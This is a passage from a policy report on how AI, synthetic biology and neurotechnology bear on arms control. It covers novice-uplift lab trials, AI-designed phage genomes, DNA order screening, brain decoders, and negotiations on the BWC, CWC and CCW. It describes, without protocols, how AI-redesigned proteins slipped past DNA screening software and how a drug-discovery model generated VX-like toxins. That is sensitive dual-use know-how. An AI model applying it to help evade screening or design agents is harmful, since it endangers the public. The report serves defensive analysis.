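| One attempt at each step | 0.05% | 0.25% | 5 times |
| Ten attempts at each step | 23% | 36% | 1.5 times |

Repeated attempts help only someone who can tell which step failed and has the resources to try it again. A government usually meets both conditions, and it can hire a specialist for each step. The same tool may therefore improve a beginner's odds of success by a much larger factor than a state's, although the beginner's odds remain far lower.

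### Beginners in a real laboratory

According to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. This raised the concern that a beginner with such a model could do an expert's work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience an equipped laboratory and a set of tasks resembling the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that doctors use in gene therapy. A randomly chosen half of the participants could use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, while the others had only the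 internet.

Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With so few successes, the result is compatible with the models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned for rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

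Their other results suggest a small benefit. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and 69 per cent of its members learned to keep human cells alive and growing, compared with 55 per cent of the other group. Across all five tasks, the team estimated that language models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

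The gap was much wider on computer-based tasks. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on biology tasks done on screen as novices with only the internet. The usual explanation for the difference is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers another explanation. The team, from RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, read the transcripts and notebooks from one of Hong's tasks, in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method before joining the pieces. The original analysis counted 56 of 60 participants in the language-model group as choosing correctly. The team found that only 29 had used suitable pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and that 12 of those 29 succeeded. They also found that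 the models had often given wrong advice.

In the chain model, participants had about a 48 per cent chance of choosing correctly and about a 41 per cent chance of succeeding at the manual work. Multiplied together, these give the 20 per cent who finished. Perfect advice about the choice would have roughly doubled the success rate. The real gain might have been smaller, because participants who chose well may also have been better at the manual work.

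Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. The trial used only models from mid-2025, so 5.2 per cent is a poor estimate of what a beginner could do now, and only another laboratory trial can provide a better one. It is also a poor estimate of the chance of making a weapon, because Hong and colleagues supplied the building, equipment and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to carry out the whole process.

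### Genomes written by AI

AI has made more striking progress in design. A genome language model learns patterns from DNA sequences, as a chatbot's model does from text, and can then write new sequences. In *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, King, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) used such models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria but not human cells. Their template was a well-studied phage with a very small genome. They released the work in September 2025 and published it in the journal *Science* in August 2026.

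TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026) reports that the models generated about 700,000 candidate designs, the team had 285 of them made, and 16 produced working viruses. Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* describes how a mixture of the new phages stopped strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to viruses. A success rate of one in 18 is adequate when designs can be tested quickly on a dish of bacteria. Nobody has a comparably quick and reliable test of how an altered virus would behave in a human population.

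Some of the people behind those models later founded Radical Numerics. In October 2026 the company announced that doctors had given a patient phages designed with its newer model (Radical Numerics 2026). TechRadar reports that about 70 per cent of one group of its designs worked, against 5 per cent of random alterations. The company changed only the protein that the phage uses to attach to its target, which is much easier than writing a whole genome, so its success rate is not comparable with the rate for whole genomes. The company has not disclosed whether the patient recovered, and IBTimes UK's *Could AI Kill Superbugs?* notes that the work has not been peer reviewed.

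### Help for a state programme

A beginner who made a pathogen could cause a terrible outbreak without giving any government a new reason to strike another, unless the affected country blamed a rival. Strategic balances depend more on how much AI helps a state that has trained staff and money, which no public experiment has measured.

If a state can repeat each step of a programme until it works, it mainly needs time, and the total time is the sum of the time spent on each step. Suppose a programme needs one year for design, two for production and seven for testing and delivery. AI that makes design ten times as fast shortens the programme from ten years to 9.1. Halving the time for testing and delivery would save three and a half years. A state that can design faster may also want to test more designs, which could use up the time saved.

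*Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) summarises a meeting that the Federation held in September 2025 for about 80 officials, researchers and company staff. Participants offered informed opinions rather than test results. They feared that AI could let states pursue novel weapons without the large institutions such work once needed, and that governments might miscalculate if they thought a rival was pulling ahead. They wanted agencies to watch for increased biological weapons activity as an early warning.

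AI developers also distinguish between helping beginners and helping experts when deciding which models need stronger safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets a "High" threshold for a model that could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. Its "Critical" threshold includes enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI began treating models as High in biology in July 2025, as a precaution. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training. Its policy at the time, since rewritten, set a further threshold at substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme.

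That last threshold is the most relevant to arms control. But each company writes its own thresholds and decides when a model has crossed them, and a foreign government has little reason to trust its judgment. A threshold also marks when a company promises to act, so crossing one does not necessarily mean that anyone has obtained a weapon.

### Screening DNA orders

A genetic design has to be made into DNA before it can be used, which gives DNA suppliers a chance to intervene. *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, by Gammack, who runs a DNA supply company, describes how suppliers usually screen orders. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a match, the supplier investigates the customer and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. AI can weaken this check by redesigning a sequence so that it no longer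 matches the databases but might still do the same thing.

In October 2025 Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues at Microsoft and elsewhere published a test of this weakness in Science. They used AI design software to produce more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 proteins of concern, then ran the sequences through four screening programs, some of which missed many of them. After the makers updated their software, the programs caught on average about 97 per cent of the versions most likely to have kept their function. The team made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have worked. The updated programs still missed about 3 per cent, though a buyer who had to place several orders would risk being caught on each one.

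NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes how the United States made screening compulsory for some buyers on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers and screen every order of 50 or more DNA letters with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has tested. New machines must block any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. An institution that violates the policy can lose its federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

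The US rules on synthetic DNA exempt private laboratories and companies that take no federal money, which is a large omission. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports further criticism from American specialists, who say that the rules don't cover the many machines already in laboratories, that biologists can alter DNA without ordering it, and that NIST may not get enough money for its new duties. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects the rules to have some effect abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers may adopt the same checks.

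Screening DNA orders can stop an amateur or expose a small group. It is a much weaker barrier to a government, which can make its own DNA or tell a domestic supplier to fill a flagged order. Better screening therefore protects the public but does little to reassure a state that fears its rival's laboratories.

### Faster detection and treatment

Defenders can use the same tools. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reprints the British government's plan for an AI Biosecurity Lab, which will work on early detection, vaccines and treatments. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million, largely as access to their models. Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns* reports another £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures.

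Early detection is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every five days, a government that notices an outbreak 15 days sooner faces an eighth as many cases. This benefit doesn't depend on whether the disease is natural or on who released it.

Physical testing is the bottleneck for vaccines, as it is for weapons. In 2020 the first volunteer received an mRNA vaccine against COVID-19 66 days after scientists published the virus's genome, but regulators did not authorise one for general use until December. Trials and manufacturing took most of that time, and AI that designed the vaccine in an hour would have saved at most a few days. The defender also has the harder job, since a vaccine has to be safe for millions of people. The defender's main advantage is being able to work openly and prepare factories and trial sites before an outbreak.

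Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* cites RAND's view that no single safeguard is enough and governments need several: restricted access to models, screening of materials, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. The chain model supports this. If four independent safeguards each stop half of all attempts, about 6 per cent get through. This calculation applies only to people who have to pass all four. A state with its own models and suppliers may avoid the first three.

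### AI that decodes brain signals

AI has also improved brain-computer interfaces, most clearly for speech. Recent speech decoders, which are programs that learn to turn a person's brain activity into words, usually work in two stages. A neural network estimates which speech sounds the person is trying to make, and a language model then uses those estimates to pick the most likely sentence.

In 2021 researchers in San Francisco decoded a paralysed man's attempts to speak at about 15 words a minute, using a 50-word vocabulary and getting about a quarter of the decoded words wrong. Two years later Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reached 62 words a minute with a vocabulary of 125,000 words and a similar error rate. In 2024 Nicholas Card and colleagues at the University of California, Davis, cut the error rate to 2.5 per cent with the same size vocabulary, though their patient spoke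 more slowly. If errors fall at random, the Stanford decoder would get a whole ten-word sentence right about 7 per cent of the time, and the Davis decoder 78 per cent. AI doesn't account for all of this improvement, because the Davis team also recorded from more electrodes in the relevant part of the brain.

All these patients had implants, wanted to be understood and spent time training the decoder on their own brain activity. Most were trying to speak aloud. In a study published in 2025, researchers decoded sentences with up to 74 per cent accuracy when volunteers with implants only imagined saying them.

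The results are much poorer without surgery. Jerry Tang, Alexander Huth and colleagues at the University of Texas reported in 2023 that they could recover the gist of a story from an fMRI scan. Each volunteer first spent 16 hours in the scanner listening to stories. A decoder trained on one person failed on another, and volunteers could defeat their own decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story. In 2025 a team at Meta tried to work out what volunteers were typing. It got 32 per cent of the letters wrong with a room-sized scanner that measures the brain's magnetic fields, and 67 per cent wrong with electrodes on the scalp.

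A spy service therefore can't use these methods to read the mind of a foreign leader from a distance, or even of an unwilling prisoner in a scanner. The language model can also turn a poor signal into a fluent sentence, so an interrogator might mistake the program's guess for the prisoner's thought.

### Genes that make neurons respond

Biology can change neurons so that light controls them. In optogenetics, researchers use a harmless virus to carry the gene for a light-sensitive protein, often from algae, into chosen neurons. The neurons build the protein into their outer membrane. When light strikes it, the protein opens a channel, charged particles flow in, and the neuron fires. Other proteins silence the neuron instead. This lets researchers control one type of cell among many mixed together, which an electrode can't do.

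Light barely penetrates tissue, so using it to control neurons deep in the brain usually requires an optical fibre. Chemogenetics avoids the fibre by giving neurons an artificial receptor that responds to a particular drug, but the effect takes minutes to begin and can last for hours. Sonogenetics uses proteins that respond to ultrasound and is still in animal research. Claims for magnetic control are more doubtful. In 2016 the physicist and neuroscientist Markus Meister calculated that the forces in several well-known experiments were far too weak for the proposed mechanisms to work.

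The best-known result of optogenetics in humans comes from the eye, where light can reach the cells without an implanted optical fibre. In 2021 José-Alain Sahel, Botond Roska and colleagues described a man blinded decades earlier by an inherited disease. They injected a gene for a light-sensitive protein into one eye and gave him goggles that turned the scene into pulses of amber light. After months of training he could find and count objects on a table, but he could not read or recognise faces.

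Nothing similar is close to being used in the brains of healthy people. The virus has to reach the right cells, usually by injection through the skull, and the immune system may attack it. Doctors have no simple way to remove the gene afterwards, so for a soldier the benefit would have to justify a permanent change to the brain. In monkeys, the effects on behaviour have often been weaker than in mice. AI may help with delivery, since researchers already use machine learning to design better carrier viruses, but it can't replace years of safety trials.

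An attacker who wanted to control someone secretly would need to deliver the gene without the victim noticing, hit the right neurons, bring a source of light, drug or ultrasound close enough, and know what the stimulation would make the person do. No one has shown that the effect of stimulation can be predicted for anything as complicated as a decision about war. In the chain model, the probability of that last step is close to zero, so improving the others makes no practical difference.

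### Whether combination creates a new danger

FAS's *Converging Risks* (2026) argues that AI changes the speed, scale and interaction of existing risks. It uses the common formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, and suggests that AI may raise all three factors. If each rose by 20 per cent, risk would rise by 73 per cent. This is a useful warning against judging each factor alone, but nobody has measured the factors, and using the formula means assuming that they multiply, which an argument for convergence has to prove.

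Combining two of these technologies would have a new strategic effect if it let a state do something that neither technology makes possible alone, such as disable a rival's retaliatory forces or attack with no risk of discovery. No public evidence shows that any pair has done this. AI with biology comes closest, because AI can already design things that biologists could not, but so far it seems only to save states time and staff. The two combinations that involve neurotechnology have produced impressive medical advances, but nothing that would alter a nuclear balance.

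This judgement could change quickly if AI began to remove physical bottlenecks as well as intellectual ones. Automated laboratories that ran reliable tests without skilled staff would be a more important sign of this than further high scores by AI models on biology exams.

The technologies can also interact in a leader's judgement, even if no weapon combines them. If missile crews fall ill and an intercepted message then seems to confirm an attack, a government may treat the two as independent evidence. But someone who saw news of the illness could have used AI to forge a message that fitted it, in which case the message would add almost no evidence of an attack. The government would need to consult both a doctor, who might recognise the illness as ordinary influenza, and a computer specialist, who might spot the forgery.

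## Treaty bodies and negotiating forums

Arms control treaties and their associated bodies mostly deal with one class of weapon at a time. A government worried about a rival's germ laboratory, drone swarms and missile-warning software would have to raise each concern in a different forum. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) each ban a whole class of weapon. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) restricts particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) limits which states may have nuclear weapons. Governments are supposed to negotiate new treaties at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva.

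| Body | Members | How it decides | Standing scientific advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | About 190 | Consensus | None yet |
| CWC | 193 | Consensus if possible, otherwise a two-thirds vote | Scientific Advisory Board of 25 |
| CCW | 128 | Consensus | None, though government experts meet on set topics |
| NPT review conferences | About 190 | Consensus in practice | None |
| Conference on Disarmament | 65 | Consensus, even on procedure | None |

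### The consensus rule

Under a consensus rule, any single participating state can block an outcome. The chair asks whether anyone objects and treats silence as agreement, so a government can let through a text it dislikes without having to vote for it or defend it at home.

When every delegation must agree, a proposal can easily fail even if each one is very likely to accept it. At the BWC's annual meeting in December 2025, 119 delegations took part. If each had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, and they decided independently, the chance of unanimous acceptance would be 0.99^119, or about 30 per cent. Under a two-thirds rule, the same proposal would be almost certain to pass. In practice, allies coordinate and most objections come from the same few governments, so the odds depend more on what those governments want than on how many delegations take part.

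That December meeting did badly even by these standards. According to the BWC *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025), delegations could not agree on a programme of work or on rules of procedure. The meeting was scheduled for three days but ended on the first, after delegations set the dates of the next year's meetings.

Military powers want the consensus rule because they don't want to be outvoted on weapons they rely on. There is also a practical argument for it, since a treaty binds only the states that join it. A text adopted over the objections of Russia or the United States would probably not restrain either, and their weapons matter most to strategic stability. But the rule also lets a state refuse with few consequences. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a set of daily accounts by the analyst Richard Guthrie, reports that at the February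 2026 talks some delegations defended consensus as the foundation of multilateral diplomacy, while others complained that it gave every state a veto.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The BWC's ban depends on purpose, a rule known as the general purpose criterion, so it already covers pathogens that AI programs may design in the future and toxins that attack the nervous system. Members don't have to keep a list of banned agents up to date, but they need someone to tell them what new science makes possible, and nobody currently has that job.

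Scientific evidence now reaches the members in scattered ways. Governments submit papers on topics they choose. Article XII of the convention requires reviews of the treaty to take new science into account, but review conferences usually meet only every five years. Members also promise annual declarations about their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks, but many do not send them. VERTIC, a London organisation that works on verification, and King's College London tested how much such declarations could reveal. They mapped the steps from obtaining an agent to making a weapon and listed the signs each step might leave. UNIDIR (2026) reports that they found important gaps.

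The 2022 review conference created a working group to recommend ways of strengthening the convention, from verification to scientific cooperation, and gave it 60 days of meetings over four years. One of the group's tasks was to design a science and technology review mechanism, a standing arrangement for giving a treaty's members expert advice on new science.

### The proposed science mechanism

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group*, which the chair circulated in October 2025, divides the work among three kinds of body.

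| Body | Members | Meetings | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from any member state that wants to nominate one | Four days a year | A broad first review of the assigned topics |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 experts, appointed by the review conference and serving as individuals | Two meetings of three days a year | A report with findings and recommendations |
| Temporary working groups | Up to 15 people, who may include outside specialists | As needed | One narrow technical question, for a limited time |

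The design is a compromise between inclusion and usefulness. A body open to every member is too large to write a good technical report, while a committee of 25 leaves out most countries, so the large body reviews a topic first and the committee then works on it in detail. Both adopt their reports by consensus but include any minority views. This is a sensible way to use consensus, because an expert who can record the reasons for disagreeing has less need to block the report. Speakers at a UNIDIR event in August 2026, who had served on or worked with similar boards, thought that recording dissent was often more useful than reaching consensus.

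Under the draft, members' compulsory dues would pay for the meetings of both standing bodies, the committee members' participation and three new full-time staff. Temporary working groups could also use donations. Poorer countries would drop out if each government had to pay for its own expert, and donors who paid instead might choose the topics, which would make the bodies less independent.

The mechanism would be slow compared with the pace of AI development. If an annual meeting assigned a topic in December, the Review Group's work would arrive in the spring and the committee's report the following December. A model that was new when the members asked about it could be two generations old by the time they read the report. A temporary working group might be faster, but the draft lets one begin only through a silence procedure, under which any state could block a study that might embarrass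 it by objecting in writing.

The experts would only advise. They could explain how AI changes the design of a virus, but could not visit a laboratory or judge whether its owner was breaking the ban. A government that fears a rival's secret programme would learn more from them about what is possible, but would not find out what the rival is doing.

### What the February and August sessions settled

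In February 2026 the delegations agreed on most of the funding plan but left the number of new staff blank. They also capped the committee's size at 25 and decided that a temporary working group should normally have 60 days' notice of a meeting, or less if its members agree. CBW Events reports that by the end of the week they had provisionally accepted about 75 per cent of the whole draft, up from roughly 60 per cent.

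The delegations could not agree on who may create a temporary working group. Some wanted only the review conference to decide, which could mean waiting five years to study something urgent. Others would let the annual meeting decide. One popular plan was also circular. It required the mechanism's chair to draw up the list of committee members before the review conference, but the mechanism would have no chair until that conference created it. The delegations will probably need a special arrangement for the first round.

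Part of the difficulty was inexperience. Several organisations had taught diplomats how scientific advice works before 2022, but diplomats change posts every few years, and Guthrie estimated that by February only a handful of those trained were still taking part.

The August session began worse. The chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, wanted formal approval for paragraphs that delegations had already accepted in informal talks, but several delegations refused. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that he sent everyone home early on the first day and told them to consider whether "they want to be serious".

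An automatic transcript of the next afternoon's meeting, the United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, shows that the consensus rule lets a state block text it does not object to because of a dispute over other text. Meyer proposed that the review conference keep a list of up to ten replacement experts. Russia raised no objection but withheld agreement because other delegations had not accepted paragraph 16, in another part of the draft. That paragraph had been about verification in February and probably still was. Russia did the same when Meyer turned to the appointment of the mechanism's chair.

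The United States, like Russia, was an obstacle to agreement. The draft included wording about choosing experts from all regions and both sexes, in brackets because delegations had yet to agree on it. Ten delegations, including Russia, China and Iran, backed at least some of this wording. The United States wanted all of it removed and refused to join them, so the brackets stayed.

Delegates had a more important argument that afternoon about who should receive the committee's annual reports. Russia, citing Article XII, wanted them to go to the review conference. Britain replied that saving up five annual reports for one conference would seriously undermine their value, and Singapore, Germany and Panama also wanted yearly reporting. Britain was surely right, since advice on AI-designed organisms could be useless after five years. But much of the discussion came from a misunderstanding. Meyer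 had asked to "remove the brackets" around the words that sent the reports to the review conference, and some delegations thought they were accepting the words while others thought they were deleting them. He later complained that they had lost half an hour for nothing. A smaller group led by Pakistan agreed the next day that the Review Group will report to members every year and the review conference will receive a compilation covering five years.

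Conflicts of interest remained unresolved. The draft allows experts from companies and military organisations, so an adviser on toxins might own shares in a firm that makes them or work in a defence laboratory. Canada pointed out that scientists routinely declare such interests. Meyer asked whether the expert or the nominating government would be to blame if the expert lied. Russia preferred to leave the vetting to governments, and India suggested a voluntary declaration. Disclosure would be useful even without penalties, because readers could take an expert's background into account, but it wouldn't reveal an expert who was secretly following government instructions.

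By the end of the week the delegations had accepted 93.5 per cent of the text, formally or in informal talks. They had agreed on how to appoint and replace committee members, and on most of what a future working group might discuss on verification. The role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting were still unresolved, because Meyer had set both aside as too contentious.

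### Why 93.5 per cent may come to nothing

Delegations accept each paragraph provisionally (*ad referendum*), on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document. If they don't, no state has to stand by the paragraphs it accepted.

Provisional agreement lets countries make concessions before the whole text is settled. Suppose a country dislikes annual science reports but will accept them in return for easier access to foreign laboratory equipment. If its concession on the reports bound it at once, it would have nothing left to trade for the equipment, so it would concede nothing until the last day. But provisional agreement also makes the percentage of agreed text misleading, because a document that is 93.5 per cent agreed still has no legal effect, and the figure doesn't reflect how much each dispute matters to the governments involved.

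The working group's tenth and last scheduled session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office, so there was no result as of 4 December. Even if the session succeeds, the working group can only recommend the mechanism to the review conference due in 2027, where any state could object again. Meyer has also warned that unless the text lets that conference put its decisions into effect immediately, they might have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

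Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the draft. The August transcript suggests that the United States also objected, at least on some points.

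A few delegates have begun to wonder privately whether a different forum would work better. Guthrie thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol would be an obvious choice. It bans the use of biological weapons in war, so its members could work on investigating alleged attacks, and on the science this requires, without the old quarrels over aid and trade. This work might improve attribution and so help to deter an attack. But because the protocol does not ban possession, the work would do less to reduce the suspicion that leads states to arm.

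### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Unlike the BWC, the CWC has its own organisation, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has inspectors, laboratories and a director-general. The convention's members fund the OPCW and meet every year as the Conference of the States Parties, most recently from 23 to 27 November 2026. TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* puts their number at 193. They try to reach consensus, but if they fail, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours, after which they can decide by a two-thirds majority of those voting.

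The treaty requires a scientific advisory board. Its 25 members serve in a personal capacity and rotate, which UNIDIR says helps keep the board independent and legitimate. They advise the director-general, who passes their findings to member states. The director-general can also set up a temporary working group after consulting the board. No government can veto the group, which is a large advantage over the BWC proposal.

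A working group on AI began work under the board in 2025. It has to consider how AI could help someone make a chemical weapon and how it could help inspectors. The first question became pressing in 2022, when scientists at an American company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, reported an experiment with software they normally used to look for medicines. They set it to favour toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and others predicted to be more poisonous. The scientists made none of the molecules, so the predictions remain untested, and a chemist would still have to find a way to produce them. The CWC, like the BWC, defines what it bans by purpose, so a new toxic chemical would be illegal as a weapon from the start. But inspectors check the chemicals on the treaty's lists most closely, and a new one would not be on any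 list.

The convention also contains the nearest thing to an existing control on a weapon related to neurotechnology. It lets police use toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control", which clearly covers tear gas. Governments disagreed about whether this exception also covered drugs that act on the brain, such as the fentanyl-type aerosol that Russian forces used in the Moscow theatre in 2002. In December 2021 the members adopted an understanding that spraying chemicals that act on the central nervous system is inconsistent with law enforcement under the convention.

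They did so by 85 votes to 10, with 33 abstentions. About 89 per cent of the votes cast were in favour, since abstentions don't count as votes cast. Under a consensus rule, any of the ten opponents, who included Russia, could have blocked the proposal.

The 2021 decision closes a loophole that worried weapons specialists. A state that stocked incapacitating sprays for its police could also have used them in a raid on an enemy command post, even though the convention already bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon of war. But the decision covers only aerosols, not injections or darts, and it does not forbid research. States that voted against it may dispute its authority.

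In June 2018, OPCW members also voted, by 82 to 24, to have the organisation identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators have since blamed Syrian government forces for several. Russia rejected the decision and the findings, so they did not produce a shared account of events, but they gave other governments a more reliable source than a rival's intelligence service. No equivalent body exists for biological attacks.

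The CWC does not cover devices such as brain implants, magnetic coils or microwave emitters, because they are not chemicals. If a foreign state had caused the illnesses among American diplomats with a directed-energy weapon, neither the CWC nor the BWC would have applied.

### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The CCW is a framework whose members add protocols, each covering one kind of weapon. In 1995 they banned lasers designed to cause permanent blindness before any army had used them widely, and this ban is their best precedent for new technology. They have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention, for more than ten years.

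Pressure for a treaty increased in 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted binding rules by the end of the year. In October the First Committee of the General Assembly, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted by the Turkish news outlet Anews, says 163 states support that call. The CCW, which would negotiate the instrument, has 128 members, so at least 35 of those states don't belong to it. The General Assembly can pass such a resolution by majority but can't oblige the CCW to follow it.

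Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) then proposed that the CCW's review conference, held in Geneva in November, launch negotiations. In the early hours of 21 November, the members agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument over two years. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and that advocacy groups blamed Russia for most of the obstruction. Meyer, who spoke for Brazil here as well, told the agency that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy".

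To "elaborate" an instrument does not commit anyone to a treaty, whereas to "negotiate" one usually means to bargain over a text that will bind those who accept it. A group of governmental experts will now draft the instrument and recommend what legal form it should take, such as a binding protocol or a set of voluntary principles.

Any opponent could have ended the conference with nothing, so the states that wanted a treaty accepted a weak mandate. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" because the way to a binding agreement remains open. That is true, but the opponents gave up little, since the members will again need consensus in 2028 and any government that dislikes the draft can block it then. The consensus rule also limited the conference's other work. Anews reports that a procedural dispute prevented it from reviewing how members were applying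 the convention, at a time when civilian casualties were rising.

Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one among themselves outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Governments did this for anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after the CCW had failed to ban either. Those treaties have more than a hundred members each and have discouraged even some non-members from using these weapons, but China, Russia and the United States joined neither. A partial treaty may be well worth having to protect civilians, but it would do much less to reassure one great power about another's drones.

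Even a strong protocol would miss most of the links between AI and nuclear war. The CCW grew out of humanitarian law, so its experts ask whether a machine can tell a soldier from a civilian and whether a person remains responsible. They have little reason to ask whether a swarm of drones near a missile base would look like the start of a counterforce attack, which is the danger Klare described. Decision-support systems would also probably fall outside the rules if a human gives the final order, even if that person approves whatever the software suggests. So would nuclear warning systems, because the convention covers conventional weapons.

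### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT is the treaty most relevant to strategic stability, because its members include the five states it recognises as nuclear powers: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to SIPRI, these five own about 96 per cent of the world's nuclear warheads. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

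The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars members without nuclear weapons from acquiring them, and obliges all members to pursue negotiations on ending the arms race and on disarmament. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors check that states without the weapons do not divert nuclear material to make them. Nobody inspects the command systems of the five members the treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states, and the treaty has no scientific board that could study those systems.

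Members take up such questions at review conferences, normally every five years. The 2026 conference was scheduled for 27 April to 22 May. The rules allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance, but members have always treated consensus as necessary for a final document. A document that the nuclear powers had voted against would mean little. The 2015 and 2022 conferences both ended without a final document. In 2015 the United States, Britain and Canada objected to a plan for talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to passages about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine, which its forces had occupied. Neither dispute concerned AI, but any passage on AI would have been lost with the rest of the document.

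AI has come up in NPT discussions mainly through papers that governments submit. In a 2022 paper, France, the United Kingdom and the United States promised to keep humans in control of, and involved in, every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. Because the promise includes "informing", it could cover the software used to warn a president of incoming missiles as well as the launch order. The three governments did not explain how much human involvement "informing" requires, so an officer glancing at a confidence score might be enough.

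A review conference could ask all five to adopt such a promise and explain what it means in practice. A common definition of human control would make it easier to notice when a state departed from it. The promise would still be a political commitment that no one could check, and it would leave out four of the nine nuclear-armed states.

### The Conference on Disarmament

All nine nuclear-armed states sit in the Conference on Disarmament. Its 65 members can negotiate on any weapon, and their agenda includes new types of weapons of mass destruction. In principle, it is the obvious place to discuss how AI, neurotechnology and synthetic biology affect the nuclear balance.

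The Conference on Disarmament has not completed a treaty since the 1990s. It finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992 and then negotiated the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, drawing on two decades of work by its Group of Scientific Experts on detecting explosions through seismic monitoring. India blocked the test ban in the conference in 1996. Its supporters got around the conference's consensus rule by taking the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority, but the treaty can't enter into force until India and several other states ratify it.

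Members of the Conference on Disarmament must agree by consensus on a programme of work each year before they can negotiate, and they nearly always fail. They adopted one in 2009, but Pakistan then blocked talks on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons because it feared the ban would lock in India's larger stocks. The presidency passes to another member every four weeks, which leaves each president little time to broker a deal.

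In the meantime, the members work through subsidiary bodies, smaller groups that each take part of the agenda. They set up five in 2018, including one on emerging issues such as new military technology. That body and three others each agreed on a report. The conference has revived such bodies in several years since. They let diplomats hear from specialists and find out where governments disagree, but they have no mandate to negotiate and can keep meeting only if the members agree. Their work on technology has produced discussion and reports, but no commitment by any nuclear-armed state.

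## United Nations, great-power and informal forums

Every UN member has a seat on the First Committee of the UN General Assembly. Unlike most of the treaty bodies, the committee decides by a majority of those voting, so no single government can block a resolution. Resolutions it adopts go to the full Assembly, which nearly always confirms them. They are not binding on governments, but the committee can still commission reports, call meetings, set up groups of experts and record how many states support a proposal.

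### The Secretary-General's report on science and technology

India sponsors a resolution each autumn on science and technology in international security. The 2024 version, in the United Nations' *Role of science and technology in the context of international security*, starts by recognising that scientific developments can have both civilian and military uses. In 2025 the committee passed only 14 of 63 drafts without a vote, including this resolution, according to a United Nations press summary. The resolution's main practical effect is to have the Secretary-General write a report.

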